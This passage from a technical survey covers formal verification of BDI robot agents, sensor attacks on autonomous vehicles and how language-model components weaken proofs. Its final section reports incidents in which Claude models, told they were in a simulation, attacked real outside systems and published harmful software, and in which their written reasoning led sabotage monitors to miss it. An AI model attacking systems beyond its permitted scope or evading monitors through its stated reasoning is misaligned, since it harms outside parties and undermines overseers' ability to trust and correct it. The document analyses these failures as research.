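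Other researchers avoid a fixed table of error rates. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses past errors to calculate a limit that a new error will probably fall within, and the limit varies with the machine's state. It then works out everywhere the machine could go if its errors stay within those limits. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), a learned model stands in for the perception system, and a verifier computes bounds on everything the stand-in could output, what the controller would do in response and where the machine would end up. The proof does not cover anything the real camera produces that the stand-in cannot.

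### False beliefs planted on purpose

All these calculations assume that errors happen by chance, but an attacker can choose when they happen. The detector's measured miss rate, though accurate, does not apply in that case. Someone who can hide the drum from the camera in all three frames raises the chance of a collision from 0.000008, or 0.02, to 1.

Like an accidental error, the attack does not invalidate any proof about the decision-maker. An agent that brakes hard on an empty motorway because an attacker made it perceive an obstacle is still doing what its designers proved it would do. Proofs of local robustness help only against tiny changes to particular images, and an object placed in the scene can change the image much more.

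However, fooling a vehicle is harder than fooling its neural network. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 121 papers on attacks and defences involving the sensors of cars, drones and ground robots. They stress that a false reading causes harm only if it persists through the later stages of processing. It may have to outweigh readings from other sensors, last for several frames and concern something close enough to require a reaction. Later stages can also make the error worse, because object-tracking software can fill the gaps between intermittent false detections.

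*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) found the same need for persistence in the CARLA driving simulator. Pedestrians wore patterns designed to make a car detect a stop sign. A single pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, and neither did two standing still. Two walking in coordination stopped it in up to half the runs.

Attacks on real cars mostly failed too. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented in February 2025) tested published methods of hiding traffic signs on four commercial car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, although some worked every time against a particular function. This is good evidence that laboratory attacks often fail to transfer to real cars, but it doesn't show how a car would fare against an attacker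 who had studied that model.

One likely reason for the failures, and one directly relevant to BDI agents, is that many of these cars remember a sign once they have detected it and forget it only after passing it. An attack therefore needs to work only once to plant a false sign, but to hide a real one it has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If an attack has an even chance of success at each of five independent moments, it has a 3 per cent chance (0.5⁵) of hiding a real sign and a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of planting a false one.

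An agent that stores beliefs faces the same choice. If it keeps the belief `obstacle` until it has passed the location, a brief camera failure does no harm, but a single false detection can stop it. If it drops the belief as soon as the percept disappears, a single false detection does no harm, but a brief camera failure can make it miss a real obstacle. A model checker can confirm that the program follows either policy, but the choice depends on whether a missed obstacle or a needless stop is worse, and on which an attacker could more easily cause.

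### Cross-checking the sensors

One defence is to make the network itself more resistant to attack. *AdROD* (2026) describes an object detector built for this purpose and reports a simulated test in which a car using it approached a stop sign carrying adversarial patches. The car stopped every time at speeds up to 35 kilometres per hour. The paper does not attempt a full safety analysis of other scenarios and attacks.

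Another defence is a second sensor. Suppose, in another invented example, that a camera and a lidar each miss 2 per cent of obstacles and each raise a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, independently of each other. The designer has to decide what the agent should believe when they disagree:

| The agent believes `obstacle` if | Missed obstacles | False alarms | To hide an obstacle, an attacker must fool | To plant one, an attacker must fool |
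|---|---|---|---|---|
| either sensor reports it | 0.04% | 1.99% | both | one |
| both sensors report it | 3.96% | 0.01% | one | both |

Neither rule protects against both attacks. The benefit also depends on the sensors failing separately. If fog blinds both sensors, the first rule still misses 2 per cent of obstacles.

An attacker can also try to make the sensors agree on a false object. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted matching false objects into the camera and lidar data of 400 recorded driving scenes, and the perception system accepted most of them as real. A detector ought to report an object when all its data show one, so the experiment mainly confirms that agreement between sensors does not show that an object is real if one attacker controls both. Khan and Hasan altered recordings rather than attacking physical sensors, and it is not yet known how often an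 attacker could do this to a moving car.

*Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recommends checking measurements against each other, but notes that an attacker who knows how they should be related can often falsify them consistently. According to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), defending against an attacker who can falsify both measurements requires either sensors that do not share the same weaknesses or hardware that verifies that nobody has tampered with a reading.

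An agent can compare its own perception with information from other vehicles, but attackers can use this channel to deceive it. In simulations for *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), one car sent slightly falsified perception data to another. This made the second car brake on a clear road in some runs and fail to brake for a stopped vehicle in others. The paper's defence detected the attack in all 22 runs, but the same researchers designed both the attack and the defence, and an attacker who knew about the defence might adapt.

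Explicit beliefs make some of these checks easy to write. A designer could store `obstacle(camera)` and `obstacle(lidar)` as separate beliefs and have the agent adopt the belief `conflict` whenever it holds one without the other. AJPF could then check a requirement such as

□(B conflict → ◇ A slow_down)

A runtime monitor outside the agent could make the same comparison if it receives both readings. The check catches an attack on one sensor, but it also lets anyone who can disturb a single sensor at will keep the robot moving slowly by keeping the sensors in conflict.

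## Tests on robots and in simulators

Running a machine tests all its parts together, including those that nobody has measured or verified, while an error rate or a proof describes only one part. Most tests of verified decision-makers have taken place in simulators or laboratories, including trials in which a robot following Asimov's laws intercepted another robot. Work on unmanned aircraft and on a nuclear inspection robot shows most clearly what tests add to proofs.

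### Rules of the Air as formulas

Human pilots must follow the Rules of the Air, a British document of about 15,000 words. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues asked whether a model checker could show that an unmanned aircraft's agent follows them too. They chose three rules, which require an aircraft to turn right if another approaches head-on, to make all turns to the left near an aerodrome unless directed otherwise (for example, by a ground signal), and to taxi only with permission.

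The first two rules conflict when another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome. The team first wrote a simple version for the model checker SPIN, which checked each rule in milliseconds, and gave the left-turn rule an exception for this case. They then wrote a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans, and AJPF took minutes or hours to check each rule. The left-turn formula printed for this agent lacks the exception, so no agent could satisfy both rules' formulas in the conflicting case. AJPF proved both formulas, so the agent presumably never held all the relevant beliefs at once.

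To test the method, the team changed the agent so that it no longer put avoiding collisions ahead of following its route. The agent then began turning right to avoid the other aircraft but turned left again to follow its route, and AJPF detected the fault.

A good pilot sometimes breaks the rule about turning right. If the approaching aircraft dips its left wing, it is probably about to turn into the path of an aircraft that follows the rule, so turning left is safer. The team added plans for this and replaced the original requirement with three, covering cases where the other pilot intends to go left, intends to go right or gives no sign. The agent satisfied all three, although it no longer satisfied the literal rule. A regulator would have to approve that exception, and the aircraft would need a sensor that can detect another pilot's intentions.

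In a larger study published in 2014, Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, checked twenty-three example properties. Eight came from the Rules of the Air, and three of those share a single formula. The other fifteen came from interviews with experts about "airmanship", the good practice that pilots follow without a written rule. Some of the formulas are much weaker than the requirements behind them:

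| Requirement | What AJPF checked | What the formula leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| turn right if an aircraft approaches head-on | if the agent believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes it is in the "emergency avoid" phase | whether the route planner steers right |
| pay attention to air traffic control | the agent always eventually believes it has polled the radio system for messages | how often it does so |
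| check the fuel before taxiing | when the agent orders a taxi route, it has a belief about the fuel level | whether there is enough fuel |

An aircraft that polled the radio system once an hour would satisfy the second formula. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the planner, sensors and flight controls to work correctly.

### What the flight simulator added

One of the rules forbids flying within 500 feet of another aircraft. AJPF's usual verification environment can supply an alert about an intruder but contains no distances, so Webster and colleagues wrote a simple model of the airspace with positions, headings and speeds. An intruder flies straight at the unmanned aircraft, a sensor detects it 20,000 feet away, and the agent orders an avoiding turn. In this model, the agent acquires the belief `separation_unsafe` exactly when the two are less than 500 feet apart. The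 requirement is then

□¬B separation_unsafe

AJPF proved this for sensor ranges from 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre. The team also ran the encounter in a flight simulator, with the agent connected to a detailed model of how the aircraft moves. With the sensor range at 20,000 feet, the closest approach was:

| Where the encounter took place | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| AJPF's airspace model, with instant turns | 1,129 ft |
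| AJPF's airspace model, with gradual turns | 929 ft |
| flight simulator | 820 ft |

The first model let the aircraft change heading instantly. In the simulator, the aircraft turned at 0.83 degrees per second, so its first turn, of 10.6 degrees, took about 13 seconds. Adding this turn rate to the model reduced the disagreement from 309 feet to 109 feet. The team suggested that the time the aircraft takes to roll might explain some of the remaining disagreement.

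The aircraft kept the 500-foot rule in all three versions. But if the rule had required 1,000 feet, the first model would have satisfied it and the simulated aircraft would have broken it. AJPF could not have revealed the mistake, because it takes the airspace model as given. An engineer could allow for the remaining error by requiring 609 feet in the model instead of 500, but the extra 109 feet comes from a single encounter at one sensor range.

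Model checking also found a fault that the simulator had missed. The agent received a fuel report at three points in its mission but deleted the resulting belief at only two of them. It could therefore hold beliefs about two different fuel levels at once and approve a route based on the wrong one. The simulated flights had not exposed this because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. AJPF found the fault in under six minutes and took almost two hours to prove that the correction worked.

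Adding physical detail to the model can reduce the range of situations AJPF checks. If the model specifies only that an alert may or may not arrive, AJPF checks the agent's response to both cases. In a model with positions and speeds, it checks only the encounters that someone has described, and if none of them is head-on, it never tests the plan for avoiding one. Webster and colleagues therefore suggest using several models with different amounts of detail. Both studies were done entirely on computers, without flying real aircraft.

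### A supervisor with one plan

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, put a verified agent on a real robot, but gave the agent far less to decide. The robot is a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini that carries out inspections for a nuclear site. Standard ROS packages plan its route and drive it. Nobody has verified these packages, and sensor noise or a wrong estimate of the robot's position can make them steer it too close to something. A separate Gwendolen agent watches for this and can override the packages.

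Engineers use the same general idea in the Simplex architecture, where a simple controller can take over from a more capable but less trusted one. Drona-Org's *SOTER on ROS* is a framework for building robots this way. Engineers can leave the more capable controller unverified and concentrate on verifying the simple one, provided that the simple one can always take control in time.

The Safe-ROS supervisor has one requirement: when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, it must stop immediately. The agent has one plan:

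```
+too_close : {True} <-
    stop_moving,
    +stopped;
```

A stop happens like this:

1. A Java program reads each scan from the lidar and finds the shortest distance in it. If this is less than 0.05 metres, the program gives the agent the percept `too_close`.
2. The new belief triggers the plan. The agent performs `stop_moving`, which sends a stop message to ROS.
3. The agent adds the belief `stopped`.
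4. A small Python program sits between the navigation software and the motors. It normally passes on every speed command, but after a stop message it sends zero instead.

The first step needs care because a lidar measures distance from itself, not from the robot's bumper. The code has to allow for the space between them, but the printed excerpt does not show where it does so.

### What the two proofs cover

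Benjumea and colleagues used AJPF to check the agent, with this property:

□(B too_close → ◇ B stopped)

In words, whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. The plan adds the belief `stopped` right after sending the message, without waiting for a sensor to confirm it. If the message gets lost or the motors don't respond, the robot can hit the obstacle while the agent believes it has stopped. The rescue robot that believed a person was free after moving some rubble had the same weakness. A more informative design would take `stopped` from the wheel sensors, but the proof would then need an assumption that the brakes work.

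The formula also sets no deadline, although the requirement includes the word "immediately". A robot moving at half a metre per second covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so a short delay can cause a collision. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking the timing separately, as Kamali and colleagues did for the vehicle platoon.

A more basic problem is that the verification environment, as printed, never supplies the percept `too_close`. Its only random choice is whether to give the agent the percept `stopped`. The agent would therefore never believe it was too close, so its plan would never run and the property would hold trivially, as it would for an agent with no plans. The listing is only an excerpt, however, and the full program may supply `too_close` elsewhere, so the actual check may not have been trivial.

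Adding a second random choice, for `too_close`, would fix the listing. The agent would probably still pass, since its plan adds `stopped` whenever it runs. Engineers can check for this kind of mistake by trying to prove □¬B too_close in AJPF. If the proof succeeds, the agent never encountered the danger during the check.

The second proof concerns the Python program that overrides the speed commands. Benjumea and colleagues modelled it in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier. They proved that the program replaces each speed command with zero while a stop request is active, and otherwise passes the command on unchanged. This rules out a simple but serious bug in which the navigation software keeps driving the robot after the agent has ordered a stop.

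In the Dafny model, however, a stop message only sets a flag, which causes the next speed command to be replaced with zero. If the navigation software crashed just after ordering the robot forward, there would be no next command to replace, and the robot would stop only if its motors stop automatically when commands cease.

The model and the description also differ on when the robot may move again. According to Benjumea and colleagues, normal driving resumes once no new stop messages arrive. In the Dafny model, the stop stays in force until a message cancels it, and the printed agent code never sends such a message. Other code must therefore send it, and neither proof shows that the path is clear when that happens.

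### Repeated stops

The team first tested the system in a simulated nuclear waste store. The robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its starting place. The supervisor stopped the robot so often that the team adjusted the navigation software to keep it away from unsafe areas. The supervisor still had to intervene several more times after that.

Benjumea and colleagues take this as evidence that the supervisor works and is necessary. It also shows that the robot relied on its safety system in ordinary driving, which makes that system's failures matter more. A supervisor that fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed will fail about once in 1,000 years if the robot needs it once a year, but about every 100 days if the robot needs it ten times a day.

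In the laboratory, the robot drove among cones and barrels. The team moved some from their mapped positions beforehand and others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected something within the safety distance. These tests are better evidence about whether the real robot stops than either proof, because they involve the lidar, the messages and the motors. But the team do not report how many trials they ran, how far from the obstacles the robot stopped or how often it stopped needlessly. The result also doesn't cover any obstacle that the lidar missed.

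The supervisor and the navigation software shared a lidar, a computer and some ROS packages, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues used this arrangement for convenience and say a final version should have separate hardware and sensors. No one had verified the operating system, or the Docker software in which the programs ran, to the relevant safety standards. The researchers limit their guarantee mainly to the supervisor's decisions, and exclude perception errors, delayed messages and unreliable motors.

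They also point out that a robot can still be in danger after it stops, for example near a hazard, so they would like a later supervisor to drive it back to a door. They concede that a hardware cut-off would do for the present task, so the BDI agent is useful here mainly as a first step towards such behaviour. But driving to a door requires locating the robot, which depends on some of the same abilities that made the navigation software hard to trust. The team suggest giving the supervisor stored waypoints and its own verified navigation module.

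The simulation showed a waste store and the physical robot drove in a laboratory, so the tests can't be compared in the way that exposed the error in the aircraft model. The University of Manchester's *Simulating the A&V Robot Lab for use in Corroborative Verification* (2026) outlines a remedy small enough for a student project, which is to simulate the laboratory and, if time allows, compare the same task in both.

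### Robots on nuclear sites

Robots already work in places like those Safe-ROS simulates. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* describes more than two years of developing and deploying them at Britain's largest nuclear site. A customised Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, inspects hard-to-reach areas and collects radiation data. Sellafield Ltd's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield*, from February 2026, reports a trial in which a four-legged robot carried a tool for taking contamination swabs in an area containing radioactive material.

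The Oxford Robotics Institute has supplied autonomous navigation and mapping for robots at Sellafield and Sizewell A, a closed nuclear power station. The University of Oxford's *Autonomous robot paves the way for future fusion maintenance* describes a 35-day trial in which an autonomous robot inspected the inside of JET, a fusion research facility.

These trials are good evidence that robots can do useful work in hazardous places, but they appear to have tested hardware, sensors and navigation rather than verified decision-makers. The published evidence on verified BDI agents seems to go no further than the laboratory, and no field trial from 2025 or 2026 was found.

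A related design may be closer to practical use. Salivio (2026), in *RAICo tests digital twin robot system for nuclear work*, describes software that can alter a human operator's commands before they reach a robot. RAICo, a robotics collaboration that also supported Safe-ROS with a fellowship, developed the software. Three nuclear organisations were exploring it in September 2026. It intervenes at a similar point to the Safe-ROS override, but corrects a person's commands instead of a navigation program's.

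### What regulators accept as evidence

Certifying an aircraft means persuading a regulator that it meets the rules for its intended use. When Webster and colleagues did their work, UK guidance was that an unmanned aircraft should be no less safe than a manned one, behave in an equivalent way and be transparent to other airspace users. Detailed requirements for autonomous control did not yet exist. Manufacturers wanted rules before investing, but regulators were reluctant to write them for aircraft that nobody was routinely flying in shared airspace.

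Webster and colleagues offered their proofs and simulations as part of the evidence for certification, and did not suggest that following the Rules of the Air would be enough. AJPF itself would need tool qualification, a rigorous assessment of whether a regulator can rely on its results. They saw a favourable trend in DO-178C, a 2011 standard for aircraft software that gives formal methods more attention than its predecessor did.

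In the UK's nuclear industry, operators present a safety case, which sets out why a system is safe enough and what evidence supports this. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a principle for safety systems that depend on software. Parkes (2022), in *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK*, explains its two parts. "Production excellence" means showing good practice at every stage, from the first specification to the finished system. "Independent confidence-building measures" are separate assessments that use different methods from the developers' own. Guerra and Sheridan quote the principle's further condition that the effort should match the reliability required.

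Model checking by the developers would count towards production excellence, and a check of the finished program by another team, with another tool, could count as an independent measure. Safe-ROS traces a requirement from English through logic to code, which is useful for showing production excellence. It offers little as an independent measure, because the same team built the system, proved the properties and ran the tests.

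The regulator, ONR, is already familiar with formal methods, and a guide to safety software on its website has a chapter on them. In *Extending the State of the Art for the use of Formal Methods*, O'Halloran, Moffat and colleagues (2025) note that people have recognised the power of these methods for decades, but that using them usually takes rare and often expensive skills. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), ONR's main guide for inspectors on the subject, made no technical changes from the previous issue and is due for a major review in December 2026.

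Researchers have written trial safety cases to find out what an autonomous robot would need. Anderson and Dennis (2023) prepared one for a hypothetical robot with AI on a UK nuclear site, as a basis for discussion with ONR and site operators. Mulvana (2024) describes another, for a robot that would help process nuclear material inside a glovebox, a sealed chamber that people normally reach into through built-in gloves.

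The glovebox case went to ONR's regulatory sandbox, where regulators and industry examine possible uses of AI before anyone applies to deploy them. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) recommends introducing AI systems in phases, to build confidence and experience, and stresses the need to understand how reliable they are. A later project concluded that industry could safely pursue a wider range of uses within the existing rules. ONR (2026) reported that the project had also produced lessons on assuring AI and fitting it into existing safety cases, and that a handbook for future sandboxes was nearly ready.

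None of this is approval of a particular robot or verification tool. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* is explicitly not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team would assess any real application. Benjumea and colleagues expect that site operators or regulators would also have to accept Dafny and the MCAPL framework, which includes AJPF, before anyone could use a system like theirs in a working nuclear store.

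## Language models as the source of beliefs and plans

The Safe-ROS supervisor had a single plan, which its developers wrote before they ran the model checker. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, can write new plans while an agent is running. It can also turn an email or a photograph into beliefs that no programmer listed. This could help a BDI agent cope with situations its programmers did not foresee. But a proof covers only the program that somebody checked, so how much of the proof still holds depends on which part of the agent the language model supplies.

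### Five jobs for a language model

| What the language model does | What remains of a proof about the agent's choices |
|---|---|
| turns text or images into beliefs | everything, if the check covered every belief the model can produce |
| proposes goals | everything, if the check covered every goal the model can propose |
| chooses among existing plans | whatever holds for any applicable plan, but nothing that relies on a fixed order of priority |
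| writes new plans | nothing certain, until someone checks the program again with the new plan in it |
| puts explanations into words | everything, because the agent has already chosen |

AJPF's search is the same whether the percept `obstacle` comes from a lidar or from a language model that has read a technician's message. The language model may be wrong more often, but that has to be measured. The proof becomes much less useful if the language model stores beliefs in its own words, as many recent systems do. If it stores "something large is lying in the corridor", a plan that requires `obstacle` won't run unless another component treats the two as equivalent.

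A language model that chooses among plans could cause harm even if every plan in the library has passed the check, because it might ignore the order of priority that makes a robot stop for an obstacle on its path. It is safer to treat the model's choice as advice. In one system from 2021, a decision tree, a much simpler kind of learned model, suggests actions by adding beliefs to an agent written in Jason. The agent then decides whether to follow the suggestion or its expert-written rules. If the suggestions come from a fixed list, a model checker can try them all.

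A language model that rewords the agent's log can't change a decision, but it can add a reason that isn't in the log. The operator would then have to read the log to find out why the agent acted.

Agiollo and Omicini give some idea of how common these designs are. Their 2025 survey covers 98 papers that use machine learning in BDI agents or in agents that resemble them, and 50 of the papers use language models. The survey includes systems that nobody designed as BDI agents, such as ReAct, in which a language model alternates between written reasoning and actions. The counts therefore say more about learning in agents generally than about language models inside programs like Gwendolen's:

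| Part of the agent | Papers that use machine learning there |
|---|---|
| planning | 62, of which 51 generate plans |
| representing beliefs | 46 |
| resolving or updating beliefs | 7 |
| filtering intentions | 3 |
| generating options to pursue | 0 |

Learning is thus most common in planning, where a proof about a fixed program is most likely to stop applying. The survey doesn't count the verified systems, but it says the verification of symbolic plans is underdeveloped. It notes that only a few of the plan generators produce plans in a rigorous symbolic form, and cites two. The others mostly write plans as ordinary text, which a model checker cannot read.

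Two of the 2025 systems in the survey use the language model only to communicate with people. Users give a BDI agent its goals and receive its explanations in ordinary language, while the agent finds its plans through purely symbolic processing. Developers could check such an agent's plan library in advance, although the language model might still translate the goal incorrectly.

### Checking a plan as it arrives

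An agent that writes a plan during operation has to check it before acting on it, or run it unchecked. AJPF took from seconds to days to check whole programs, which is far too long for a robot facing an obstacle. A single plan is much smaller to check, provided that it can be translated into logic.

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had language models do the translating:

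1. The language model reads an English description of the objects, the possible actions, the goal and a proposed plan.
2. It writes a formal model in which each fact is a yes-or-no variable and each action has conditions and effects. A counter takes the model through the plan's steps in order.
3. It writes the goal as a temporal logic formula, ◇goal.
4. The model checker NuSMV tests whether the plan reaches the goal.

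They tried this on a simplified version of PlanBench, a collection of planning problems, where the task was to say whether each plan was valid. As a baseline, they asked the same language models to judge the plans directly. Their accuracy figures leave out translations that NuSMV could not use, so the last column here counts those as failures:

| Language model | Method | Unusable translations | Accuracy on the rest | Correct out of all plans |
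|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | direct judgement | none | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o | translation and NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5 | direct judgement | none | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 | translation and NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% | 89.3% |

Translating into logic made both language models less accurate, and with GPT-5 it took three times as long. GPT-5's mistakes were mostly cautious ones, in which the check rejected a valid plan. This happened to about one valid plan in 15, whereas only about one in 180 of the plans it accepted was invalid.

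Ramani and colleagues argue that a formal check provides a guarantee that a language model's opinion cannot. But the guarantee applies to the translation of the plan, not to the plan itself. They found cases where GPT-5's translation passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. They did not report how many, and the accuracy figures don't show this, since a faulty translation can still produce the right verdict. Newer language models may translate better, but their translations would still need checking.

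The check also covers much less than AJPF's does. A plan in this test is a fixed list of steps with known effects, so its model has essentially one run. Nothing unexpected can happen in that run, so a plan can pass even if it includes no steps for handling a blocked corridor.

### Asking a person to approve the rules

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) added a human check on the translation. In one task, a counsellor has to escort three members of a family through a hospital, one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together. GPT-4 drafts a plan. It also extracts the rules from the counsellor's request and translates them into temporal logic, then back into English. The counsellor ticks the rules that are right. A model checker tests the plan against them, and if the plan breaks a rule, GPT-4 gets the result and tries again, up to three attempts in total.

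Twelve people used the full system, two reduced versions and GPT-4 alone. They rated the full system significantly higher than GPT-4 alone for performance, usefulness and satisfaction, but these ratings don't measure how many of the plans were correct. The clearest evidence about translation errors comes from the reduced version without the rule-review step. Five of the twelve gave up on it after at most two attempts because it had mistranslated their rules and they couldn't fix the mistakes.

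Reviewing rules in English cannot catch every error, because the model checker uses the formula and not the English sentence. Some of the example formulas that Lee and colleagues printed for GPT-4 to work from are wrong. One is meant to require a robot to keep cleaning until it has finished or its battery is dead. A stray "not" changes the second condition to the battery *not* being dead, so a robot with a charged battery satisfies the formula without cleaning anything. Another is meant to say that a dinner party takes place on Wednesday at six, but even on a generous reading it requires only that the party happen then or later. A user who saw only the English sentences, which are correct, would have no reason to object.

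The system also lets users set how strictly it enforces each rule. It checks each plan against a random selection of the rules, and rules with lower settings are less likely to be selected, so a plan can pass when a rule it breaks is left out. One participant set the rule against anyone travelling without the counsellor to 70 per cent, although in the scenario this was a hospital safety protocol. This flexibility is useful for arranging a week's errands, but a safety rule needs to stay at 100 per cent.

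*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify agents built on language models, found no study that model-checked plans for realistic long tasks, which can involve hundreds of actions. Asking the language model to review its own plan is easier, but the survey points out that a model that writes an unsafe plan can also generate a justification for it.

BDI developers have two ways to avoid checking plans under time pressure. They can have the language model draft plans before release, and add them to the library only if the enlarged program passes AJPF's search. Or they can let the agent write plans freely and put a verified supervisor between those plans and the motors. The supervisor's guarantee doesn't depend on who wrote the plan, but it covers only the few dangers the supervisor can detect.

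### Beliefs and intentions in name only

Many recent agents consist of a language model running in a loop with memory and software tools. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, complains that "agentic AI" is often a new label for what researchers have long called intelligent agents, including BDI agents. Developers also sometimes apply BDI terms to parts of a system that don't do what those terms originally described.

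In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) equates an agent's memory and notes with beliefs, and its active plans and queued tool calls with intentions. Under Nowaczyk's approach, the language model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but the surrounding program must adopt, monitor and revise them according to explicit rules. In the example design, a language model diagnoses an overheating vehicle battery and suggests running the vehicle at reduced power. Other components check the suggestion against known hazards, simulate it and allow only reversible commands within set limits. If any check fails, the system does nothing to the vehicle and calls a person.

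Without such a program, the labels guarantee very little. In the shopping example, the agent cannot start its plan unless `has_money` is in the belief store. A language model with the note "you have no money" in its memory will probably not try to buy food, but no rule connects the note to the action, so a model checker cannot verify that it won't.

Such notes can still improve an agent's work. In *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) put formal definitions of business roles, concepts and procedures into the prompts of three language models. Over 1,800 runs in five industries, agents with the definitions were significantly better at using the right business measures and keeping to their roles than agents without them. Tuan works for the organisation behind the platform used in the study, so an independent test would be useful. The platform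 does not check the agents' output against the definitions, and Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that an agent can break even perfect instructions.

Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) try both arrangements in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, which defines a formal vocabulary for questions such as which beliefs led to a given desire. In one experiment, they include the vocabulary in a language model's prompt. In the other, they build it into a rule-based agent platform that converts data into beliefs and back and, unlike the prompt, gives an engineer a belief store that rules act on.

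### Told that it was a simulation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and people can be tempted to treat this text as a belief store. Anthropic did so after its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the internet connected. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

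In September, Anthropic (2026) revised this account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own reports of them. The new analysis focuses on three incidents, each involving a different model.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside machines installed. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as simulated. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies labelled 79 per cent of the evidence as probably real. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the evidence to be probably real in its reasoning at only about 1 per cent of its actions. So the model could recognise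 the evidence, but during the task it explained the evidence away or ignored it.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When it made the signs of a real system clearer just before the model committed to publishing the software, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays, with or without the clearer signs. If its stated belief in a simulation had been the reason for going ahead, weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of replays.

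In an unreleased research model, by contrast, the written reasoning clearly affected behaviour. The model broke into several outside systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed this moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. It always stopped if Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the target was real, and never stopped if the sentence stated that the target was simulated. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, because one changed the evidence and the other changed the reasoning, but they show that written reasoning can influence what a model does without reliably explaining why it does it.

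Other, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 27 per cent of its answers when Anthropic described the question as private, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify these answers. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into words found signs of "this is real" in 19 per cent of the actions where the reasoning called the setting simulated. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats their results as inconclusive. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) cites separate research in which language models had signals about their own reliability but did not use them when choosing actions.

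Unreliable reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as an investigator. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the setting was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

### Checking the incidents against the rule

Suppose that someone had applied Fisher and colleagues' requirement to these models, taking each model's written reasoning as its beliefs. The verdict would depend on how the requirement defined harm:

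| Model | What its reasoning stated about the target | "Never attack what you believe is a real outside system" | "Never attack what you believe is outside the exercise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | simulated, with brief doubts | met almost throughout | met almost throughout |
| research model | simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped | met | met |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | a real company, but part of the exercise | broken | met |

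Claude Opus 4.7 had found a real company with a name like the fictional target's and assumed that it was allowed to attack it. Only the first rule would have caught this. For the other two models, both rules would have passed nearly everything, for the same reason that they would pass an agent unaware of any danger. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions less often, but whenever they did, they had first stated that the setting was simulated. The check would therefore have approved every harmful action they took. Because the setting really was simulated, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

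The verdict would also depend on which source the checker used for the model's beliefs. Soon after Claude Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions. By the time it published, the figure was close to zero. A checker that relied on these answers would have rejected the decision to publish but allowed the publication itself. A BDI agent avoids this ambiguity because it stores its beliefs explicitly.

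Requiring a positive belief would not have helped much here. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, as its instructions had told it. The belief needed support from something other than the model and its instructions. A designer could have a separate network monitor supply the belief `isolated`, and require that

□(I attack → B isolated)

This approach treats "no internet access" as an assumption that a runtime monitor should test, like the cruise control's assumptions about its driver. If the monitor had detected the open connection, and every action had to pass through a program that enforced the rule, the program would have blocked the attack from the start. Anthropic also believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

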